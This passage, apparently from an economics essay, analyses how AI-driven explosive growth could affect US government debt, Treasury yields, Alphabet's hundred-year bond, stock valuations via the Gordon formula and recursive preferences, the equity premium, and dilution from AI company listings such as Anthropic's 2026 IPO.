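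To value the government's future surpluses, Kung and colleagues start from the thirty-year projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the budget for Congress. They discount each year's surplus at the Treasury yield plus 2.6 percentage points, because surpluses are risky and depend on how the economy does. The surpluses expected over the next thirty years are worth minus $12.5 trillion, since the CBO projects deficits, but investors pay $32.1 trillion for the debt. Kung and colleagues reconcile the two figures by assuming that the surpluses after 2055 are worth $44.6 trillion, which would require some later correction to the budget.

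An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year then adds $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, and an extra 0.5 points adds $6.5 trillion. These estimates include the effect of real interest rates rising about as much as growth. If rates stayed constant, the gains would be $2.5 trillion and $13.3 trillion.

Other projections support the effect on the debt itself. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reports a CBO scenario with the same half point of extra growth. Bales ran simulations with smaller gains and a constant interest rate.

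| Projection | Extra growth (percentage points a year) | Debt without it (% of GDP) | Debt with it (% of GDP) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, in The Irish Times | 0.5 | 156 | 113 | 2055 |
| Kung and colleagues | 0.5 | 172 | 124 | 2055 |
| Bales | 0.2 | 185 | 161 | 2056 |
| Bales | 0.4 | 185 | 139 | 2056 |

(These are not fully independent, since all of them start from CBO projections and Bales takes the response of taxes and spending from Kung and colleagues.)

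The effect on yields is much less certain. Kung and colleagues write that yields would fall by 0.70 percentage points if markets fully priced in an extra 0.1 points of growth, but later in the same post they give 1.01. They also give two values, 1.07 and 1.53, for the percentage by which revenue rises when output rises by 1%. The higher numbers look like remnants of another version of the calculation. A gain of $1.3 trillion is 4% of the debt's value, which matches a fall of 0.70 points if the debt's duration is about six years, a reasonable figure for Treasuries.

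The budget figures in the post don't add up either. In the post, growth that is 0.1 points slower for a decade lowers revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by $43 billion. That should widen the deficit by at least $529 billion, but the post has $388 billion. The costliest of the four scenarios in the 2026 edition of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* widens it by $379 billion. Federal revenue over the decade should be roughly $70 trillion, so a loss of $572 billion fits the higher revenue response of about 1.5, while a response of 1.07 would mean a loss of a little over $400 billion. The lower value therefore seems safer.

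Even 0.70 points is probably too much. Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues (2026), in *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates*, estimate that each percentage point on the expected ratio of debt to GDP adds 0.01 to 0.02 points to the natural rate of interest and 0.02 to 0.03 points to the extra yield on ten-year Treasuries. In Bales's simulations, an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower the debt ratio by about 3.5 points after ten years and 12 after thirty. Together, these estimates imply that yields would fall by 0.1 to 0.6 points, depending on how far ahead investors look. The faster growth itself would raise real rates by about 0.1 points. Bales assumes a fall of 0.3 points and calls even that highly optimistic.

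Kung and colleagues note the political risk that Congress may give the money away. In 2001 the CBO expected surpluses of $5.6 trillion, and tax cuts in that year and in 2003 used up much of the improvement. AI-driven growth might also bring new costs. Bove (2026) reports an estimate by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve that AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of this. Fortune (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found AI could fully reverse the rise in debt only if the government did not support the workers AI displaces.

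Job losses do not necessarily wipe out the fiscal gain from faster growth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, modelled faster growth with job losses and a shift of income from workers to owners of capital. In their most severe scenario, debt reaches about 126% of GDP by 2056, according to Columbia Gorge News, compared with 175% in the CBO's baseline. A country whose workers lost their jobs to AI systems owned abroad might not see this gain, because it would bear the costs of the boom without receiving much of the tax revenue.

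### From half a point of growth to 30%

The fiscal argument is plausible for small changes in growth but not for explosive growth, because a government that becomes extremely rich still pays its bondholders only what it promised.

In the earlier two-state example, an extra dollar was worth 1 in the ordinary state and 0.1 in the boom. Suppose the government will inflate away a fifth of its debt in the ordinary state but repay in full in a boom. If a boom is impossible, a bond that promises $1 is worth 80 cents. If a boom has an even chance, the bond is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 45 cents. If the government also inflated away a fifth of the debt in the boom, the bond would be worth 44 cents. The prospect of being rich therefore lowers the price by 36 cents, while the better public finances raise it by only one cent, because the extra repayment comes when the bond's owner has least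 use for the money.

Now suppose instead that growth is certain to be half a point faster for twenty years, and that this is enough for the government to repay in full. Investors end up about 10% richer than they would have been, so a dollar is worth about 0.9 times as much to them, and the bond's price rises from 80 to about 90 cents. In this example, full repayment can add at most a quarter to what the bond pays, so the bond gains value only if investors end up less than 25% richer. Over twenty years, that means less than about 1.1 points of extra growth a year.

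The same limit applies to yields, because a premium for default or inflation cannot fall below zero. The thirty-year zero-coupon bond in the previous section was worth 41 cents at ordinary growth, and 0.15 cents once investors were certain that 30% growth would start in year ten. If its yield had also included a premium of two percentage points, the bond would have started at 22 cents. It would still have fallen to 0.15 cents once investors were certain of the faster growth, even if the whole premium had disappeared.

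Kung and colleagues also argue that bondholders gain from uncertainty about AI. They calculate that an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, while one point less would lower it by only 87%. They compare this to a call option, whose owner can gain a lot but lose only a limited amount. But the 108% is a gain in the value of the government's surpluses, and bondholders have no claim on a surplus beyond what the government owes them. For Treasuries to double in price, yields would have to fall by about 12 percentage points, from a little over 4% to far below zero, and at that point investors would rather hold cash. The rest of the gain would go to taxpayers, or to whoever Congress chose. Because a lender's gains are limited, more uncertainty about whether the government can pay should usually lower the price of its bonds.

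### Lending to an AI company

In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, borrowed £1 billion for a hundred years. The bond pays 6.125% a year and matures in 2126, according to *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet in the sale. The last technology company to sell a bond this long was Motorola, in the late 1990s, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Tech's First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026).

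The hundred-year bond is less sensitive to a rise in interest rates than its maturity suggests, because much of its value comes from early coupons. For each £1,000 lent, the holder receives £61.25 a year. Discounted at the bond's own interest rate, the coupons from the first twelve years make up about half of its value, and the final repayment adds less than £3. If investors became certain that explosive growth would start in year ten and raise interest rates by 28 percentage points from then on, the bond would still be worth about £550.

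Very long bonds with tiny coupons are far more sensitive to interest rates. Austria sold a hundred-year bond in 2020 with a coupon below 1%, and by February 2026 it was trading at less than 30% of its face value, according to LongPort's *Alphabet issued a century-long pound bond for the first time*. The price fell without a default, because interest rates had risen.

Alphabet's lenders also take the risk that the company fails, and they do not share in its success. In return for the risk, the bond was due to yield about 1.2 percentage points more than UK government bonds, according to Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026). If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, this would cover a default risk of about 2% a year. A company with that risk every year has a 13% chance of lasting a century. (Investors probably think Alphabet is safer than this, since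 some of the extra yield compensates them for holding a bond that is harder to sell.)

The value of a company's bond depends on when the company is likely to fail, as well as how likely it is to fail. AI companies are most likely to fail if AI disappoints, which is when investors are poorer and need the money more. In the two-state example with even odds, a dollar received in the boom is valued at only 10 cents. Suppose an AI company repays its debt in full in the boom but only 40 cents on the dollar otherwise. Its bond is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25 cents. If a company is ruined by AI instead, and pays 40 cents in the boom but in full otherwise, its bond is worth 52 cents. A safe bond is worth 55 cents. Someone who wants to profit from a boom therefore has little reason to lend to the companies that would create it, unless the yield is very high.

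The risk of disappointment is considerable. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $381 billion in 2025 and were on course to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter write in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this investment.

Lenders have started to charge more for this. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that the extra yields on many of these companies' bonds have risen since late 2025 towards the usual level for sound borrowers. Lenders also distinguish between the companies. Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*, a summary of a Reuters report, says that the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years rose from 0.3% to 1.5% of the amount insured in less than a year.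 The higher figure exceeds the extra yield Alphabet was paying to borrow for a hundred years.

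## Why stocks can fall in price and still do better than bonds

Holders of Alphabet's hundred-year bonds will never receive more than 6.125% a year, while its shareholders' returns have no such limit. But the prospect of a boom does not guarantee a higher share price today, because it also raises interest rates, which reduce the present value of future profits.

### Steady growth and the price of a stock

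The Gordon formula gives the price of a stock whose dividends grow at a constant rate forever:

P = D / (r − g)

Here P is the price, D the current yearly dividend, r the yearly return that investors require, and g the growth rate of dividends. With each later year, growth raises the present value of the dividend by g and discounting lowers it by r, so the present value shrinks by r − g a year. Payments that start at D and shrink at that rate forever add up to D / (r − g).

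Small changes in r − g move the price a lot. Cochrane (2018), in *Stock Gyrations*, gives the example of a market priced at 40 times its yearly dividends, which means that r − g is 2.5%. If the gap narrows to 2%, the price rises 25%, to 50 times dividends. If it widens to 3%, the price falls 17%, to 33 times dividends.

Cochrane wrote this in February 2018, when US shares were falling even though the economy looked unusually healthy. One possible explanation was that faster growth raises r as well as g. Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption and nothing is uncertain. The Ramsey rule then sets r at ρ + γg, and the price-dividend ratio becomes

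P/D = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

The table shows this ratio with impatience, ρ, at 2%.

| γ | P/D at 2% growth | P/D at 3% growth | P/D at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | no finite value |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 3.1 |

At γ = 1 the extra dividends and the extra discounting cancel out, as they did in the two-state example. At γ = 2 the stock loses seven eighths of its value when growth jumps from 2% to 30%, even though its dividends will grow fifteen times as fast.

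Cochrane thinks γ is between about 0.5 and 2 and more likely above 1, in which case good news about growth lowers stock prices. The survey evidence on interest rates suggests a value below 1, with an average estimate of 0.53. If γ were still 0.53 at 30% growth, stocks would have no finite price.

### A lower price and a higher return

In the γ = 2 case, a share that pays $1 a year sells for $25 until investors learn that growth has jumped permanently to 30%. The price then drops to about $3.13. A new buyer gets a 32% dividend yield plus 30% annual dividend growth, which adds up to the 62% return that investors now require. The price had to fall to make that return possible, because this year's dividend is still $1.

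A shareholder who sells immediately after the fall loses most of their money. One who reinvests the dividends has $25 again after about three and a half years, and within four years has more than they would have had without the boom. One who spends the dividends loses no income, since they receive the same $1 this year and more in every later year.

Cochrane makes the same point about long-term investors in general, and compares them to people who hold long-term government bonds after interest rates rise. In both cases the price falls and then recovers. The comparison fits less well for what the owner ends up with, because the bond can recover only as far as its promised payment, while the share's dividends keep growing.

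### Dislike of risk and dislike of uneven spending

So far γ has stood for both a dislike of gambles and a dislike of uneven spending over time, but a person can have one without the other. Someone might refuse a fair bet on their salary and still be content to live modestly at thirty and lavishly at sixty.

Economists separate the two with what they call recursive preferences. Risk aversion keeps the symbol γ, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution gets its own symbol, ψ. If growth is certain, the price-dividend ratio is then

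P/D = 1 / (ρ + (1/ψ − 1)g)

and risk aversion has dropped out. Whether growth raises or lowers the price now depends on whether ψ is above or below 1.

*Pricing Long-Lived Securities in Dynamic Endowment Economies* (Tsai and Wachter, 2018) shows that something similar holds when growth is uncertain and the economy can have sudden disasters or booms. In its model, the ratio of investors' wealth to their consumption is proportional to I^(1 − 1/ψ), where I is larger when future prospects are better. If ψ is 1, the exponent is zero and the ratio doesn't depend on future prospects. Wachter and Wachter assume a ψ of exactly 1 in their model of AI, and they calculate that a claim to all future consumption sells for 49.5 times current consumption in every AI scenario and at every level of risk aversion.

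The intuition is that news of faster growth has two effects on a shareholder. The share is a better purchase than it was, because it will pay more, and that is a reason to buy. But the shareholder is also going to be richer, and would like to spend some of that wealth now, which is a reason to sell. With ψ above 1 the first effect is stronger and prices rise. (The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues and the paper by Tsai and Wachter each contain a sentence that swaps the two cases. The worked example in the draft and the formula in the paper both have prices falling when ψ is below 1.)

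According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists often set ψ below 1, while people who study asset prices typically set it above 1. Best and colleagues estimated it at 0.1 from homeowners' mortgage choices. With that value, the formula above would price stocks at 5 times annual dividends with 2% growth, and at less than five months' dividends with 30% growth. The support for values above 1 is less direct. Tsai and Wachter, for example, find that such a value helps their model match the volatility of stock returns and the level of the risk-free interest rate, but that is a reason to prefer it only for someone who already trusts the rest of the model. The mortgage estimate, however, comes from ordinary household borrowing decisions, and it is a stretch to apply it to a world where incomes double every two and a half years.

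### What an infinite price means

When γ is 0.5 and growth is 30%, investors require a return of 17% on a dividend that grows by 30%. Its value today therefore rises by 13% for every further year they have to wait. The dividend due in ten years is worth 3.7 times this year's dividend, and the one due in fifty years is worth 665 times as much. Adding these up forever gives no finite total. (The Gordon formula produces a negative number here, which means nothing.)

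Nobody would pay an infinite price, so the assumptions cannot all be true. If people valued distant dividends this highly, everyone would try to buy shares and nobody would sell.

Suppose 30% growth lasts for twenty years, rather than forever, and then returns to 2%. With γ at 0.5, the stock's price rises from 100 to about 1,440 times its dividend. With γ at 1, it stays at 50 times. With γ at 2, it falls from 25 to 3.2 times, almost exactly as far as it would if the boom were permanent. All three values of γ are within the range that economists take seriously, so the same boom could raise stock prices fourteenfold, leave them unchanged, or cut them by 87%.

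Wachter and Wachter face the same limit when they value AI companies. The companies have a finite value only if expected productivity growth stays below the discount rate, and Wachter and Wachter check that their numbers meet this condition. The check matters because, as Tsai and Wachter note, other economists have found cases in which a standard approximation gives a reasonable-looking price even though the true problem has no solution.

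Super-exponential growth makes the difficulty worse when γ is below 1. If the growth rate rises without limit, it eventually becomes high enough that each dividend adds more to the sum than the one before, however impatient investors are. When γ is 1, the ratio still stays at 50. When γ is above 1, the sum converges even faster than under steady growth, because people in the far future are so rich that another dividend is worth almost nothing to them.

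In some growth models, output becomes infinite on a finite date. Suppose consumption and dividends double in ten years, reach ten times their starting level after eighteen, and become infinite after twenty, when money becomes useless because everyone already has whatever they want. Then only the first twenty years of dividends count towards the stock's price. The stock is worth about 9 times its current dividend at γ = 2, 16 times at γ = 1, and 31 times at γ = 0.5, compared with 25, 50 and 100 times under steady 2% growth. This boom lowers the price in all three cases, even at γ = 0.5, where permanent 30% growth would have raised it without limit. The price falls mainly because dividends after year twenty are worth nothing. Under steady 2% growth, those dividends made up 45% of the stock's value at γ = 2, 67% at γ = 1 and 82% at γ = 0.5.

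(This depends heavily on the assumption that money becomes useless. Without it, the mathematics has nothing to offer after year twenty.)

### The same date, with and without a boom

It is therefore very uncertain whether stocks will rise or fall, but much easier to judge whether they will do better than bonds, because the heavier discounting applies to both.

Suppose that by a given future date a boom has multiplied consumption by G and a company's dividend by G^s, relative to what they would otherwise have been. The exponent s measures how the dividend responds to the boom. If s is 1, the boom raises the dividend by the same factor as consumption. If s is 0, the boom doesn't affect the dividend, and if s is negative, the boom reduces it.

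An extra unit of consumption on that date is worth G^(−γ) times as much as it would have been without the boom. A bond's fixed payment is the same size as before, so its value today is multiplied by

G^(−γ)

The dividend is G^s times as large, so its value is multiplied by

G^s × G^(−γ) = G^(s − γ)

With G = 10, γ = 2 and s = 1, the bond payment keeps 1% of its value and the dividend keeps 10%. A stockholder would lose 90% of their money on paper but still have ten times as much as the bondholder. The next table shows other combinations for a tenfold boom.

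| γ | Fixed payment keeps | Dividend keeps, s = −0.5 | Dividend keeps, s = 0.5 | Dividend keeps, s = 1 | Dividend keeps, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 100% | 316% | 1,000% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 10% | 32% |

The dividend's value rises only if s is larger than γ. Tsai and Wachter (2014), in *Rare Booms and Disasters in a Multi-sector Endowment Economy*, assume that dividends respond more strongly than consumption does, so booms raise stock valuations in their model even though ψ is 1. But the dividend beats the fixed payment in every row as long as s is above zero. Its advantage is always G^s, the factor by which the dividend has grown. The argument about γ therefore matters for the direction of stock prices but not for this ranking.

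If AI killed everyone, shareholders and bondholders would both get nothing, so the risk of extinction isn't a reason to hold bonds instead of stocks either. Andrews and Farboodi show that if two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices does not depend on the probability of futures in which money is worthless. For example, if investors come to believe there is an even chance of extinction before that date, a dividend and a bond payment both lose half their value.

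The restriction to a single date matters because a stock pays dividends far into the future, while many bonds mature much sooner. Suppose investors with γ = 2 learn today that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in year ten and stay there. The stock drops from 25 to about 10 times its dividend, a loss of 59%. A zero-coupon bond due in year thirty loses more than 99.99% of its value, but one due in year ten loses nothing, and its owner can then lend the proceeds at 62% a year.

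The usual advice to own stocks instead of bonds therefore holds for long-term bonds. It holds for short-term bonds only if γ is below 1 or dividends grow faster than the economy. At γ = 2, an investor who was confident that other investors would soon come to expect a boom would do best in short-term loans, second best in stocks, and worst in long-term bonds.

Before the boom is certain, the stock's lead over even a long bond may be small. In the two-state example with γ at 2 and an even chance of a tenfold boom, the bond sells for 50.5 cents and the stock for 55. The nine extra dollars that the stock pays in the boom are worth only 4.5 cents to investors today. If they later become certain that the boom is coming, the bond falls to 1 cent and the stock to 10, so the stock goes from being worth about 9% more than the bond to being worth ten times as much.

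### Three assumptions

The 1% and 10% figures depend on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: the investor's consumption grows with the economy, dividends keep pace with it, and companies and borrowers pay what they owe.

If an investor's consumption does not grow, a dollar during the boom is worth as much to them as before. For this investor, the bond keeps its full value, and a dividend that has grown tenfold is worth ten times as much. The stock still does better than the bond, but neither loses value. An investor whom AI makes poorer has even more use for the stock. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) argues that people who buy AI shares to protect against this can push up the shares' price.

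Consumption may also be the wrong measure of what money is worth to some investors. A commenter on the forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish about stock prices points out that a donor who wants to influence how AI turns out has much more use for money if AI matters soon than if it doesn't. A dollar in the boom might be worth more to that donor than a dollar today, and stocks that pay off in a boom would then be cheap at their market price.

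Shareholders could still do better than bondholders if dividends grew much more slowly than the economy, for instance because new companies won most of the business. Bondholders would do better only if the boom reduced dividends. With s at −0.5, a tenfold boom cuts the dividend to about a third of what it would have been.

The remaining assumption is that shareholders and bondholders both still get paid. If the dividend has grown tenfold, shareholders who expect someone to seize nine tenths of it do as well as bondholders who are certain to be paid. This break-even point assumes that the seizure is equally likely whether investors are rich or poor. If the seizure would happen mainly in futures where investors had also lost everything else, they would worry about it more, and the bond would look better.

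### Why a chance of a boom raises the equity premium

The equity premium is the extra return that investors expect from stocks over a safe bond. The usual explanation is that stocks do badly in crashes, when everyone is short of money, so investors demand compensation for holding them. A chance of a boom also raises the premium, because much of a stock's expected payoff would come when investors are already rich and have little use for more money.

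In the two-state example, with γ at 1 and an even chance of the boom, the stock costs $1 and pays either $1 or $10, an average of $5.50. Over twenty years, that is an expected return of 8.9% a year. The bond costs 55 cents and pays $1, a return of 3.0% a year. The equity premium is therefore 5.9 percentage points, even though stocks cannot crash in this example. If the boom were impossible, both assets would cost $1 and pay $1, so there would be no premium.

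With γ at 2, the prospect of a boom cuts the stock's price by 45%, to 55 cents, but raises its average payoff from $1 to $5.50. Its expected return therefore rises from zero to 12.2% a year.

Wachter and Wachter give an approximate formula for a boom that might arrive in any year. It adds to the equity premium roughly

(yearly probability) × (proportional rise in the stock) × (proportional fall in the value of a dollar)

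If there is a 1% chance each year that consumption and stock prices double, the possibility of a boom adds 0.01 × 1 × 0.5, or half a percentage point, to the premium at γ = 1. At γ = 3, a dollar loses seven eighths of its value in the boom, and the addition is about 0.9 points. It can never exceed 1 point, however risk-averse investors are, because a dollar's value cannot fall below zero. A 1% chance that consumption and stock prices halve also adds half a point at γ = 1, but at γ = 3 it adds 3.5 points, four times as much as the boom.

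All this relies on stocks doing well when a boom arrives, even though a boom makes them fall in many of the earlier examples. The price can fall at first because news of faster future growth raises the discount rate immediately but raises dividends only later. As the extra output arrives, dividends rise and the share price rises with them. In the γ = 2 case above, the ratio of price to dividend stays at 3.1 after the initial fall, and both then grow by 30% a year.

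Tsai and Wachter point out that shareholders collect this premium only if the boom happens. If the two-state economy stays ordinary, the γ = 1 investor who paid $1 for the stock gets $1 back after twenty years, while the bondholder earns 3% a year. An observer looking back would conclude that stocks had been a poor investment, even though their expected return was almost three times as high as the bond's.

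Tsai and Wachter use the possibility of a great boom to explain a long-standing puzzle about the stock market. Shares that are cheap relative to a company's accounting value (value stocks) have tended to beat expensive ones (growth stocks), without being obviously riskier. They argue that growth companies would gain most from such a boom, so investors paid more for their shares and earned lower returns when the boom did not come. In their calibrated model, value stocks return about three percentage points a year more than growth stocks. The explanation is ingenious but hard to test, because it depends on an event that investors expected but that never happened.

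Investors who buy stocks in case of explosive growth should expect to earn less than bondholders for as long as the boom doesn't happen, and they can't tell from those returns whether they paid a fair price.

### Stock prices as a signal

Chow and colleagues think it is "simply futile" to use stock prices alone to guess how soon the market expects transformative AI. People often do this because rising share prices seem like an obvious sign that investors believe in AI.

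Part of Chow and colleagues' reasoning is that, because of the discounting problem, more growth might raise stock prices or lower them. Hopes of a boom and fears of extinction also move stock prices in opposite directions, whereas both raise real interest rates. Even if all goes well, an AI company might not keep its profits. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns when they wrote, and a government might nationalise a company that had built something so powerful. The company that succeeds also may not be on the stock market. As a comparison, they ask readers to imagine buying car company shares at the start of the twentieth century.

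A commenter on the post accepted most of this but thought the conclusion was too strong. The commenter argued that the discounting problem applies to the whole market, so one can look at the price of chip makers relative to other companies. Chip makers are mostly publicly traded and hard to displace, and they should profit from almost any route to advanced AI. The commenter noted that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161% in less than a year, while Chow and colleagues were advertising a cumulative return of 162% on a long-term bet that real interest rates would rise.

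This objection is good but limited. Comparing two stocks removes much of the uncertainty about discount rates, for the same reason that comparing a dividend with a bond payment does. But it does not show what investors expect for the economy, because chip makers' shares would also soar if the companies earned enormous profits while world output kept growing at 3% a year.

The level of the whole market is harder to interpret. In Cochrane's figures for 2018, the dividend yield was about 2.5% and the long-term real interest rate was about zero. By the Gordon formula, the equity premium therefore exceeded expected growth by about 2.5 percentage points. A premium of 4.5% with growth of 2% would have produced the same share prices as a premium of 7.5% with growth of 5%. A belief in AI booms makes those pairs even harder to tell apart, because it raises both expected growth and the equity premium.

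## Which companies and owners would receive the profits

Stocks beat long bonds in a boom only if dividends rise, and most of the examples so far are based on the assumption that they do. Over the twentieth century, dividends per share grew much more slowly than output, and in more than half of the countries with long records they fell after adjusting for inflation. An index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company, may therefore grow more slowly than the economy, even though many people who buy stocks this way expect it to keep up.

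### Growth and returns across countries

In *Economic growth and equity returns*, Ritter (2005) compared 16 countries from 1900 to 2002 and found that stocks tended to return less in countries where output per person grew faster, with a correlation of −0.37. Japan grew fastest, at 2.9% a year, and its stocks returned 4.1% a year after inflation, compared with 6.7% in South Africa, which grew slowest, at 0.9%.

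With so few countries, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. It also depends heavily on South Africa, without which Ritter's figures give −0.24. In *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors*, Hsu, Ritter and colleagues (2022) found correlations of −0.31 for 21 countries up to 2019 and 0.19 for 15 emerging markets since 1988, neither distinguishable from zero. So growth has not reliably helped shareholders, but there is no good evidence that it hurts them.

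Returns also depend on the price investors paid. If they foresee fast growth, they pay more for shares at the start and may earn a mediocre return even when the growth arrives. From 2000 to 2019, China's output per person grew by 8.4% a year and its dividends per share by 8.0%, but its stocks returned only 5.5% a year because investors had paid so much for them.

Dividends are the better measure for a comparison with bonds. Ritter thinks that whether a country grows at 3% or 7% a year should make no difference to its shareholders in the long run. If that were also true of 30%, the exponent s from the previous section would be zero, and stocks would have no advantage over bonds. China's dividends suggest that s can be close to 1. (The company data that Hsu and colleagues use are rough. They have Brazilian stocks returning 9.9% a year while earnings per share fell by 7.2% a year, which is hard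 to believe over 24 years.)

### Customers

Ritter's explanation starts with competition. Suppose a company charges $100 for a service that costs $90 to provide, and AI cuts the cost to $30. If no rival has the same AI, the company can keep its price and earn $70 per sale instead of $10. If every rival has it, they undercut one another until the price is about $33, and the company earns about $3. It then needs about three times as many sales to earn what it did before. Airlines grew enormously without making their owners rich, as Ritter notes, while cigarette makers earned high returns for theirs in a declining industry.

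This is a serious problem for someone who owns only AI companies, but a smaller one for someone who owns an index fund. If prices fell by two thirds in every industry, profit margins stayed the same, and customers bought ten times as much, a company that used to earn $10 would earn $33. At the lower prices, that $33 would buy ten times as much as the $10 did. Competition reduces profits as a share of the whole economy only if it also narrows profit margins. *Earnings Growth* (Bernstein and Arnott, 2003) found that US corporate profits stayed at 8–10% of GDP from 1929 to 2000, apart from the Great Depression.

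AI could raise or lower profits' share of output. Margins would shrink if anyone could have an AI system copy a rival's product. But profits could also take a larger share of output than ever before. Ritter argues in part that workers capture the gains, because their wages rise when they have more capital to work with. If AI does the work instead, that money goes to customers or owners.

### Companies the public cannot buy yet

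Much of the profit might go to companies outside the index. Railways made up 63% of the value of US stocks in 1900 but only 0.2% when Ritter wrote. Computing and drug companies went from nothing to 34% of the value by the end of 2000. An index fund buys such companies at the market price after they list, so its owners miss the earlier growth.

Microsoft was worth less than $1 billion when it went public in 1986, so the public could share in nearly all of its growth. Anthropic was already worth $965 billion when it filed to go public (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). On 18 November 2026, it announced an offer price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Trading began the next day at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin,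 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). But the whole offering was only about 6% of the company, and it gave buyers almost no control. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares by the time the offering closed on 20 November, while a value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies a total of about 18 billion.

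SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs large AI data centres, raised $75 billion when it went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026), but it had not yet decided when to list (Telecompaper, *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*). Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had been public for years.

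By late 2026 the public could buy shares in much more of the AI industry than a year earlier, but at prices that already reflected expectations of great success. A $1.5 trillion company whose value grew a hundredfold would be worth $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Explosive growth could make that possible, but the company that reaches such a value may not exist yet.

### New shares

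Nearly all the shares in Anthropic's offering were new shares issued by the company, and existing owners sold only about 24 million. Each old share now represents a smaller part of the company, which investors call dilution.

Dilution need not cost the old owners anything. Suppose a company worth $100 has 100 shares and sells another 100 at $1 each. With the new cash it is worth $200, and each share is still worth $1. The old owners have half of a company that is twice as large, and they lose only if the company sells the new shares too cheaply. (If $111.50 was a fair price for Anthropic, selling at $83 cost its old owners about $32 billion, or less than 2% of the company.)

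However, dilution makes a company's total profits grow faster than its profits per share. Bernstein and Arnott measured the gap between economic growth and dividends per share from 1900 to 2000.

| Countries | Yearly growth of output | Yearly growth of dividends per share, after inflation | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 2.8% | −0.5% | 3.3 |
| Nine damaged by war | 2.7% | −1.4% | 4.1 |
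| Seven others | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| United States alone | 3.3% | 0.6% | 2.7 |

As a check, they compared the total value of US shares with an index of share prices. The two would grow at the same rate if companies never issued shares. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, total value grew 5.5 times as much as prices, so the number of shares must have grown by about 2.3% a year. This figure overstates how much of the economy's growth shareholders missed, because total value also rises when an existing private company goes public.

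Investors who reinvested their dividends did much better than the table suggests. US stocks returned 6.7% a year after inflation, twice the growth rate of the economy. These investors used their dividends to buy some of the new shares.

It is hard to know how the gap would change if growth were ten times as fast. The next table shows three possibilities for ten years of 30% growth, which would multiply output by 14. A bond's payment would stay at 1 throughout.

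| Assumption | Yearly growth of dividends per share | Dividend after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The gap stays at 2.3 percentage points | 27.7% | 11.5 |
| Dividends grow about a quarter as fast as output, as in the seven countries without war damage | 7% | 2.0 |
| Dividends shrink about half as fast as output grows, as in the nine countries with war damage | −15.6% | 0.2 |

Bernstein and Arnott argue that rapid technological change can make factories and equipment worthless as surely as bombs do, and that companies must then raise new money to replace them. This seems too pessimistic, because wars also brought severe inflation, price controls and confiscation, which hurt shareholders, and because a company with obsolete equipment can at least choose whether to replace it.

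But the constant gap is probably too optimistic, because a faster boom needs more investment. If growth comes mainly from building AI systems to do the work, companies will have to pay for chips and power stations. Those that use their own profits will pay lower dividends at first and higher ones later. If a company sells new shares instead, much of the later profit will go to the new shareholders.

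### Old companies

*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that a major invention can lower the value of the whole stock market before raising it. Large, established companies are often slow to adopt new methods, so their shares fall when investors see the new technology coming. The companies that will profit from it are still private or do not exist yet.

The computer is one example. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic 2000) reports that US stocks fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, and stayed near that level for ten years while computing power became cheap. By 1996 they had reached 132% of GDP, but companies already on the market in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981.

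*The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000) rejects the usual explanation for the fall, which is the rise in oil prices. Jovanovic's summary notes, among other reasons, that shares in industries that used a lot of oil fell no more than others, while shares in industries that relied most on information technology fell the most. This is suggestive, but an explanation based on information technology requires investors in 1973 to have understood the microprocessor's importance long before most companies owned one. Inflation above 10% and a deep recession could have lowered share prices without that foresight.

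Jovanovic also tracked companies that had listed before 1935. As a group, they lost 2.2% of their share of the market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. At those rates, the group would lose half its share in 20 to 30 years. At ten times those rates, it would take two or three years.

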